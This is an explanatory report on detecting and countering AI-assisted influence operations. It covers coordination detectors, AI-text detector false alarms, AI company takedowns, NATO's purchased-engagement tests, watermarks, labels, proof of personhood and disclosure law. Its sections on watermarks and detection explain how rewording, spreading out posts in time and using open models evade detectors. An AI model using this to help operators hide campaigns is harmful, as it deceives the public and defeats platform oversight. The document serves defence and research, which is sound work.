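Luceri and colleagues tested detection methods on operations from six countries that Twitter had removed. They scored the methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random account from the operation as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method that dropped weak similarities between accounts scored only 0.52 to 0.72, depending on the behaviour compared. A model that combined five kinds of behaviour and learned from known operations did much better. With all six countries' accounts mixed together, 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation, and it found 70% of all the operation accounts.

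*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an account's behaviour changes from one session to the next. Ordinary people change moderately, while accounts in the same campaign tend to change in the same way. Across 32 campaigns, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method finds. Older methods averaged 0.53 to 0.76.

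Iannucci and colleagues report much lower scores. Their best method had a median F1 of 0.40 across all kinds of activity, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the tests were. Ariyarathne and colleagues classified each account using the correct labels of all the others in its campaign, so their method may be better at finding the remaining accounts in a known campaign than at discovering a new one.

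An account's behaviour can also be more revealing than its writing. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom had links to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Given only three actions from each user, a classifier that used the kind of action scored 91.4% on a version of F1, while one that used the text scored 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began with several new discussions, whereas most newcomers begin by replying to somebody. A language model can easily rewrite a post, but that doesn't change what the account does. However, the Reddit data come from 2015 to 2018, when people ran these accounts, and AI agents may behave differently.

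### When AI varies the wording and timing

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real platform belong to an operation. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding AI-written campaigns about invented events to a copy of real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels covering conflicts in the Middle East. They never posted the campaigns on Telegram.

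Searching for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than guessing once an AI had reworded each post. Searching for simultaneous posts failed in the same way when the campaign spread its posts over several hours. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, finding every campaign that pushed its story four times a day on each channel, even when half the channels posted in Russian and half in English.

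Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each of ten channels pushed a vague story once a day, the ten channels ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign. In the hardest case, a detector set to find eight of the ten campaign channels would also have flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or about 32 if all 195 were active. Only a fifth of the flagged channels would then belong to the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies but none of the eight Israeli ones, probably because channels that repeat the same news sources look coordinated.

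When operators keep a campaign quiet to avoid detection, people have fewer chances to see the story, so detection efforts can limit even operations that platforms never find.

Many operators still don't vary their behaviour much. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated accounts that relied on copied text and reposts from the same few sources. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested detection methods on a network of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. Methods that looked at shared reposts or timing scored 0.99, because the accounts boosted each other and were active at different hours from real users. These results don't include the best-hidden networks.

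### Why detecting AI-written text isn't enough

Platforms could instead run AI-text detectors on what accounts post. As with comments to officials, though, many of the accounts a detector flags will belong to real people. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which AI runs 5,000, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags

5,000 × 0.90 + 995,000 × 0.01 = 4,500 + 9,950 = 14,450 accounts

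Only 31% of these are AI-run. If the platform banned them all, it would ban more than two real people for every AI-run account.

The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, which varies widely in practice. The studies of AI text in newspapers and on web pages discussed earlier give three examples. The table applies their rates to the same platform, still assuming the detector catches 90% of AI-run accounts.

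| Where the false-alarm rate comes from | False alarms | Accounts flagged | Share that are AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test of the detector used on newspapers | 0.08% | 5,296 | 85% |
| English web pages from before 2022 | 4.5% | 49,275 | 9% |
| Bilingual web pages from before 2022 | 28.5% | 288,075 | 2% |

The 85% is probably too optimistic for social media, because a post gives a detector much less text than a newspaper article does. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. Running a detector on all of an account's posts together would help with accounts that post a lot.

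Tests on equal numbers of real and fake accounts can mislead for the same reason. Ariyarathne and colleagues' results imply that their method wrongly flagged about one in nine ordinary accounts. On this platform, only about 4% of the accounts it flagged would belong to an operation.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag honest people who use AI to write. Suppose a platform has 995,000 real users and 5,000 AI-run accounts. If a tenth of the real users had a chatbot polish their posts, the detector would flag 99,500 of them along with the AI-run accounts. It would also miss accounts that write nothing themselves, like those that spread Doppelgänger's posts.

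Combining text detection with a test for coordination works better. Suppose the coordination test also catches 90% of AI-run accounts and wrongly flags 1% of others, and the platform applies it to the 14,450 accounts from the first example. It flags 4,050 AI-run accounts and about 100 real people, so 98% of the flagged accounts are AI-run. This only works if the two tests make different mistakes. Volunteers for a real campaign who write with AI and share the same links could fail both tests, so someone still needs to check who they are before the platform bans them.

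### What AI companies can see

An AI company can see an operator planning a campaign and drafting its posts, sometimes with a plain statement of their purpose, while a platform usually sees a post only after it is published. Anthropic found that an operator in Bangladesh had used Claude to invent at least 300 news stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Users at three Iranian state institutions hid their locations but repeatedly told Claude their employers and job titles. Platform investigators rarely get such clear evidence of who the people behind an operation are or whether they mean to deceive.

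AI companies know much less about what happens to the text after their models produce it. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi stories. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them was the main reason for the difference. It could learn this only by looking at the platforms.

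The companies can also refuse to help, but an operator may carry on without them. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later exposed the campaign by having ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that it had gone ahead anyway. The reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

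Banning an account doesn't always keep its owner away. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the people behind them to try again, so it has built detectors for the same way of working. A Kenyan operator used Claude to write batches of 50 posts in which supposedly ordinary citizens praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found that operation after OpenAI reported repeat activity on OpenAI's platform, which suggests that the operator had returned to OpenAI while also using Claude.

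These are individual cases, so we don't know how many banned operators return. Companies try to make returning harder by sharing indicators, such as web addresses, account names and other technical traces an operator leaves behind. One company's discovery can help others find the rest of a network. Anthropic, for example, shared the technical identifier that linked the French agency's news sites. Companies also get tips from outsiders, such as the one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner that led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

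### Buying fake engagement as a test

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, tests platforms by buying fake engagement and tracking what happens to it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round of tests, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers created 28 fake accounts and 126 non-political posts on seven platforms, then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this engagement.

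Fake engagement is very cheap. Ten euros would buy 156,000 views on X. A fake account cost about one euro cent on Instagram or X, and 72 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. The researchers say the fake engagement they bought cost €252, though their summary gives the same figure for a separate test with adverts.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement gone after four weeks |
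|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the researchers give both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. That average gives each platform equal weight, and it falls to 43% without VKontakte. Removing an account often left its likes and comments in place, so readers of a post would have seen the same inflated numbers.

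Delivery also slowed. Within 72 hours, sellers had provided about 76.5% of what the researchers ordered, down from 96% in 2024. They were quickest on TikTok and Instagram and slowest on VKontakte. In the test with adverts, Instagram ended up with more than three times as many fake comments as the researchers had paid for, while TikTok had none.

No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported, and X removed only 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of posts that the researchers showed it, but not from the others, so it could evidently recognise the activity once somebody pointed it out.

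These tests measure how well platforms deal with cheap bots, but a skilled operation might be harder to find. The tests may also overstate how much removal helps. Storm-1516's video about a US Senate candidate spread widely within a day, so removing its fake shares a month later would have made little difference.

Tracing payments to sellers could help where removal is too slow, because a seller that lost access to its payment services would have trouble serving customers on any platform. Latvia's financial intelligence unit examined the researchers' ten cryptocurrency payments and could fully trace four. One seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address in just over two years.

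### What has changed since 2024

The NATO tests suggest that platforms have become better at removing fake accounts, even though some have relaxed other rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its restrictions on posts about subjects such as immigration. It still acts against covert networks, including the Iranian campaign it stopped in March 2026. In October 2026 X suspended many of Doppelgänger's accounts within days.

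This work has become harder for outsiders to check. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that X published no enforcement figures for the period they tested and that Meta gives figures for Facebook but not Instagram. TikTok published the most and was the only company that agreed to discuss the results with them.

Researchers have also lost access to data. According to Luceri and colleagues, Twitter had released more than 141 sets of posts from operations in 21 countries. Studies published in 2026 still rely on old Twitter data, which is one reason we know so little about how well detection works against current AI. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use. Access has improved in the European Union, where approved researchers have been able to request internal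 data from the largest platforms since October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The US government has closed most of the offices that tracked foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it, and the department closed a smaller successor in April 2025. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned platforms about foreign accounts. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that she would cut back the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

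Supporters of these closures say they protect free speech. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of pressuring platforms to suppress Americans' opinions in the name of fighting misinformation. A platform may feel unable to refuse a request from a government that regulates it, and the government may be wrong. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in August 2024 that officials had repeatedly pressured the company to remove posts about Covid-19, including jokes. He also said that in 2020 Meta had limited the spread of a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son after the FBI warned of a possible Russian operation. The story turned out not to be Russian disinformation. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard a case about this kind of pressure but did not decide whether the government had broken the law, because the people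 suing had not shown that officials caused the removals.

The free-speech argument is strong when officials ask platforms to remove lawful posts by Americans. The Telegram experiment gives it some support, since a detector that looks for quiet campaigns can flag some political communities far more than others. The argument is much weaker against public warnings that a foreign government is behind an account, because these leave the post up and let readers decide. Private warnings to platforms are harder to judge, as the New York Post story shows. The government could have kept sending them but published each one, with the platform's response, after a fixed delay, so that outsiders could see how often officials were wrong.

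## Labels, proof of personhood, informed readers and law

Platforms and AI companies can remove an operation only after somebody finds it. Other defences are meant to mark AI-written text wherever it appears, limit how many accounts one person can run, prepare readers, or make concealment illegal.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that shows an AI probably helped to write the text. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could end with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Claude doesn't use "grey" more often overall, and readers don't notice the watermark. But anyone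 with the key can work out which word the watermark would have selected at each point, then count how often the text matches.

Suppose a letter about a bypass contains 100 choices between two equally good words. If a person wrote it, about 50 will agree with the key by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

If Claude wrote the letter and nobody changed it, all 100 agree. If someone edits it lightly and 60 of the original choices survive, about half of the other 40 will still agree by luck:

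60 + 40/2 = 80

That is six standard deviations above 50, and fewer than one in a billion human letters would score so high. If someone rewrites the letter so thoroughly that only 20 choices survive, the score falls to

20 + 80/2 = 60

About one human letter in 35 would score at least 60, so the detector can no longer reliably distinguish AI writing from human writing. Short texts have the same problem. In human social media posts with only ten such choices, all ten will agree by luck in one post out of 1,024. A platform that checked a million such posts and flagged every full match would be wrong about nearly 1,000 of them.

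In real text, unlike in this example, the candidate words are rarely equally good, and sometimes only one is right. Anthropic points out that factual passages leave few word choices for a watermark to use. This limitation matters because messages full of facts tend to persuade people best.

### What a watermark can't tell an editor

Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. The editor of the Port St. Joe Star could have run the column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" through it and found nothing, because the Iranian operators had used ChatGPT. Google has been working with other companies, including OpenAI and Apple, on its own watermarking technology (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). This might eventually let one tool check text from several companies. For now, Anthropic offers its detector only to certain organisations,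 such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*).

A watermark also doesn't identify the user or show whether they meant to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could have their text marked as AI. Light proofreading probably leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. An honest press release that a charity translates with Claude could therefore have a stronger watermark than a Claude-written article that a propagandist has heavily reworded.

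The biggest gap is text from models that don't add a watermark. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. A company that hasn't signed may still mark its text. But when people run an open model on their own machines, they control how it picks words and can leave the watermark out.

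### Signed records for images and video

Images and video can carry a signed record of their provenance (where they came from and how they were made). Camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies use the most common standard, C2PA. The camera or program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

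A signed record is stored with a picture but, unlike a text watermark, isn't part of the content itself. Taking a screenshot or saving the image in another format can remove the record, and an image without one may still come from an AI. The system is therefore better at helping honest people prove where a picture came from than at catching dishonest ones. For example, a news agency could attach a record to its photographs of a flood. An operator who wanted to fake such a photograph would have to forge the signature or trick a real camera, perhaps by pointing it at a screen. This only helps if platforms keep the record and viewers look at it.

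### What an "AI-generated" label changes

Readers can learn directly from a label that AI wrote a text, while watermarks and signed records are meant for software to read. Researchers have tested whether labels make AI-written text less persuasive.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most participants believed the labels, including 94.6% of those told the author was an AI. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96, so the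 AI label probably removed less than a fifth of the effect, if it removed any.

The test may have slightly favored the AI. The researchers labeled it an expert, corrected its factual errors, and chose policies on which few people had firm views. A label that simply said "AI" might have a larger effect on an uncorrected article about abortion.

Labels seem to make people doubt images. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That would be about six or seven points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. Willingness to share fell by less.

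The difference between images and arguments makes sense, because a photograph of a flood is evidence only if someone photographed a real flood, while an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. News stories fall somewhere in between, because readers rely on a reporter having checked what happened. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK. An AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which labels sometimes made misinformation seem more credible and reduced trust in correct information.

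Earlier studies of AI labels gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds because of it, so experiments that measure opinion before and after reading are a better guide to persuasion.

If only honest publishers label their AI-written text, readers may also start to assume that a person wrote everything else, which would help operators who hide their use of AI. In the experiment on policy messages, 39% of those who saw no label thought the author was human and 31% thought it was an AI.

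### Telling people what a text is for

People may respond more to learning that someone is trying to persuade them than to learning that they are talking to a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Opinion moved by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

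The AI label could make little difference here, because 98–99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Readers of a planted article usually don't know that an AI wrote it, so the finding about intent is more useful for indirect persuasion than the finding about labels. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative, but didn't become noticeably angrier.

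No covert operator will publish its instructions to the AI, but a platform that has identified an operation could tell readers who paid for a post and why, instead of just deleting it. We don't know whether this would halve the effect of an article, as it did for a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect the benefit to weaken as people get used to such notices. A platform that named the wrong sponsor would itself be spreading false information.

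### Proof that an account belongs to one person

Proof of personhood would let someone show a platform that they are a real person with only one account there, without revealing who they are. A typical design works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that the applicant is real and doesn't already have a credential.
2. The applicant's phone generates a secret number and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer signs it without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
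3. When the person joins a platform, the phone combines the secret with the platform's name to produce a code. It also produces a mathematical proof that an issuer has signed the secret, without revealing the secret itself.

A person always gets the same code on a given platform, so a second account would be obvious. Their codes on other platforms are different, so companies can't use the codes to link a person's accounts across platforms.

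Requiring proof of personhood would make networks of fake accounts much more expensive. The NATO researchers found that fake accounts on X cost about one euro cent each, so 1,000 cost €10. If an operator instead had to pay 1,000 real people €20 each to use their credentials, the accounts would cost €20,000. That would make many scams unprofitable, but a government could easily afford it. The operator would, however, risk one of those people telling a journalist.

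Rented credentials are a serious weakness because a credential doesn't show who is writing. Its owner can hand the account to an AI agent and never look at it again. Schroeder and colleagues add that criminals can hijack verified accounts, that millions of people have no formal identity documents, and that systems using fingerprints or eye scans create privacy risks. They think regulators should focus first on companies that sell fake engagement and influence operations.

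Platforms must also decide which issuers to trust. A government that runs influence operations could issue credentials to citizens who don't exist. If platforms rejected all credentials from that country, they would also exclude its real citizens, including those who oppose the government. Dissidents may also be unwilling to visit a passport office before criticising the government, even if the cryptography is sound. A platform could make the credential optional and show a badge on accounts that have one, but users might then ignore everyone without a badge.

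### Preparing readers in advance

Teaching people what to expect doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking with a language model that tried to change their views. In one study, another group also learned the model's specific motives. The warnings gave some protection, but participants read them immediately before the conversation, and few people get a reminder just before each post in a news feed. Warnings also did little against slanted writing assistants and repeated claims.

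*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) includes a test outside the laboratory. The researchers ran short video advertisements on YouTube explaining tricks such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, they asked users to identify the trick in an example. Those who had seen a video did about 5% better than those who hadn't. This approach, called prebunking, is cheap enough to reach millions of people. But people who recognise a trick may still be persuaded by it, and an AI-written article that persuades by listing facts may not use any of these tricks.

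Media literacy lessons have had larger but uneven effects. Guess and colleagues gave people tips for spotting false news (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, 2020). The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among highly educated Indians online, but had no effect in a mostly rural part of northern India. Tips like these could help someone notice the odd web address of a Doppelgänger copy, but would help much less with a column by an invented journalist in a real newspaper.

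Schroeder and colleagues warn that prebunking can also help operators who want people to doubt everything. They suggest a browser tool that flags posts likely to come from a swarm and lets readers choose whether to hide them. The tool would have the same problem with false alarms as a platform's own detectors, but a wrongly flagged user would lose only some readers rather than their account.

### Community Notes

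X adds corrections to misleading posts through Community Notes. Users propose a note, others rate it, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes. To manipulate them, an operator would need accounts with rating histories on both sides, which are much harder to build with simple bots than with a well-run swarm.

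*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received a note with estimates of how they would have spread without one. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%. Over a post's whole life they fell by only about 11%, because most of the sharing had already happened. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note:

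0.11 / 0.46 ≈ 0.24

If notes appeared when half of the reposts were still to come, the total reduction would be about 23%, roughly twice as much. This is the best argument for letting AI write them. In July 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, but people still rate them. AI can draft a correction in seconds, but the note doesn't appear until enough people have rated it. If AI proposes too many notes, each may take longer to get enough ratings.

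Speed would have mattered for Storm-1516's video about a Senate candidate. Notes are less useful when an operation publishes nothing false. If a fake nurse gives her opinion of a bypass, the only claim a note could correct is that she exists.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. A reform known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but it left most of Article 50 alone, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The one delay gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of generative systems that were already on the market. That date has now passed. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out four duties relevant to persuasion:

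| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| A company that provides a chatbot | Make sure users know they are talking to an AI | It is already obvious |
| A company that provides generative AI | Put machine-readable marks in the output | Help with standard editing |
| An organisation or professional that publishes a deepfake | Label it visibly | A lighter duty for obvious art, fiction and satire |
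| An organisation or professional that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest | Label it visibly | A person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt.

The duty to label text is the one most relevant to indirect persuasion, and how much it covers depends on its exceptions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a site that posts AI-written articles on EU policy without proper human review has to label them. The reviewer has to examine the substance and check facts, so a quick spell-check isn't enough. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible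 easy to find. LKM, with its invented journalists, would struggle to meet these conditions, and French authorities could fine it.

But a European newspaper probably doesn't have to label an AI-written column from an invented journalist if an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for honest journalism, but it also covers the method that worked best for the Iranian operation. An AI-written letter to a councillor usually needs no label either, because the European Commission doesn't consider professional correspondence between individuals to be published text.

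The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms instead of authors. The largest platforms and search engines must assess each year whether their services create risks such as coordinated manipulation, and act to reduce them. One measure they can take is marking realistic fake images, audio and video, whether or not someone made them with AI. Platforms can do this without the operator admitting anything, so it is better suited to countering covert campaigns than Article 50 of the AI Act. How much it helps depends on how thoroughly platforms investigate, and they have an incentive to report that their services are fairly safe.

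### American law

The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign material, and said only that existing bans on misrepresentation apply regardless of the technology used. Those bans cover candidates and their agents, not foreign governments or private firms abroad, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*.

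Prosecutors rely on older laws about sanctions, money laundering and unregistered foreign agents. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Russian network of AI-generated personas on X, some of which posed as ordinary Americans. This approach can shut down an operation, but usually only after a long investigation.

Several states, including California, require automated accounts to identify themselves in some circumstances, and California has now added SB 1159. Federal policy could weaken these laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

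### Why covert operators ignore disclosure rules

Covert operators can't comply with disclosure rules without giving up the operation. A fine is also little threat to a Russian company the EU has already sanctioned. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues that the AI Act can put pressure on foreign states only indirectly, through the commercial tools and platforms they use. Even this pressure fails if operators run a modified open model on their own machines.

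Disclosure rules still have some use against people the law can reach. Many operations depend on commercial firms, such as the French agency and the marketing companies behind the net neutrality comments. Proving that an agency failed to label its articles may be easier than proving that it meant to mislead anyone. A legitimate advertiser may also refuse to work with a supplier that breaks the law. The rules would do more if they required publishers to disclose who paid for political material, since hidden sponsorship does more harm than the use of AI does. The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest building on that approach for persuasive AI.

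### The case against regulating political speech

Most of politics is trying to change people's minds, and a government that can punish misleading persuasion can use that power against its critics. Officials would have to decide which claims are deceptive, often during an election in which their own jobs are at stake.

Anonymity also protects people. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, in the case of a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. Someone who criticises an employer or a local police force online may have equally good reasons to stay anonymous. A law that forced every account to reveal its owner would expose these people, and a foreign operator would evade it by giving a false name.

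Compulsory AI labels are less of a burden, but Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that they would make readers trust true headlines less, including those by immigrants who used AI to write in a second language.

These objections are strong against laws that restrict opinions or ban AI-written political text, but much weaker against laws that prohibit forging a real person's signature, secretly taking a foreign government's money to campaign, or selling fake followers. A court can decide whether someone did these things without deciding whether their opinions were right. These laws would leave some manipulation legal, such as a domestic activist running twenty fake personas, but platforms can remove those accounts under their own rules.

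### Comparing the defences

Because losses multiply at each of the six steps from writing to decision, a defence that halves any step halves the final effect, but only among the people it covers:

overall reduction = share of the audience covered × reduction among them

If a notice about a post's sponsor halves the post's persuasive effect on readers who see the notice, but only 10% of readers do, the overall reduction is 5%. If a platform instead removes the post after 40% of its potential readers have seen it, the effect on those readers remains, but the overall reduction is 60%.

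| Step | Main defences | What they can do | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Refusals, account bans, watermarks | Raise costs and help investigators recognise long, lightly edited texts | The operator uses another model or runs its own |
| Publishing | Proof of personhood, checks on authors | Make fake accounts and invented journalists more expensive | Rented identities, editors without time to check |
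| Being seen | Takedowns, Community Notes | Notes cut later reposts by about 46% | Most sharing happens before the note appears |
| Being believed | Labels, warnings, disclosure of intent | Disclosing intent halved the effect of a chatbot | AI labels hardly affect arguments, and operators hide their intent |
| Being remembered | Asking people to judge a claim when they first see it | Greatly weakens the effect of repetition | People rarely do this while scrolling |
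| Affecting a decision | Polls, checks on who sent a comment | Stop fake letters from passing for public opinion | They don't help if the public has really changed its mind |

Defences at the first two steps hinder the operator only if they cover most of the available models and outlets, since one unmarked model or one careless outlet may be enough. However, officials can use defences at the last step, such as commissioning a poll, without knowing whether an operation exists.
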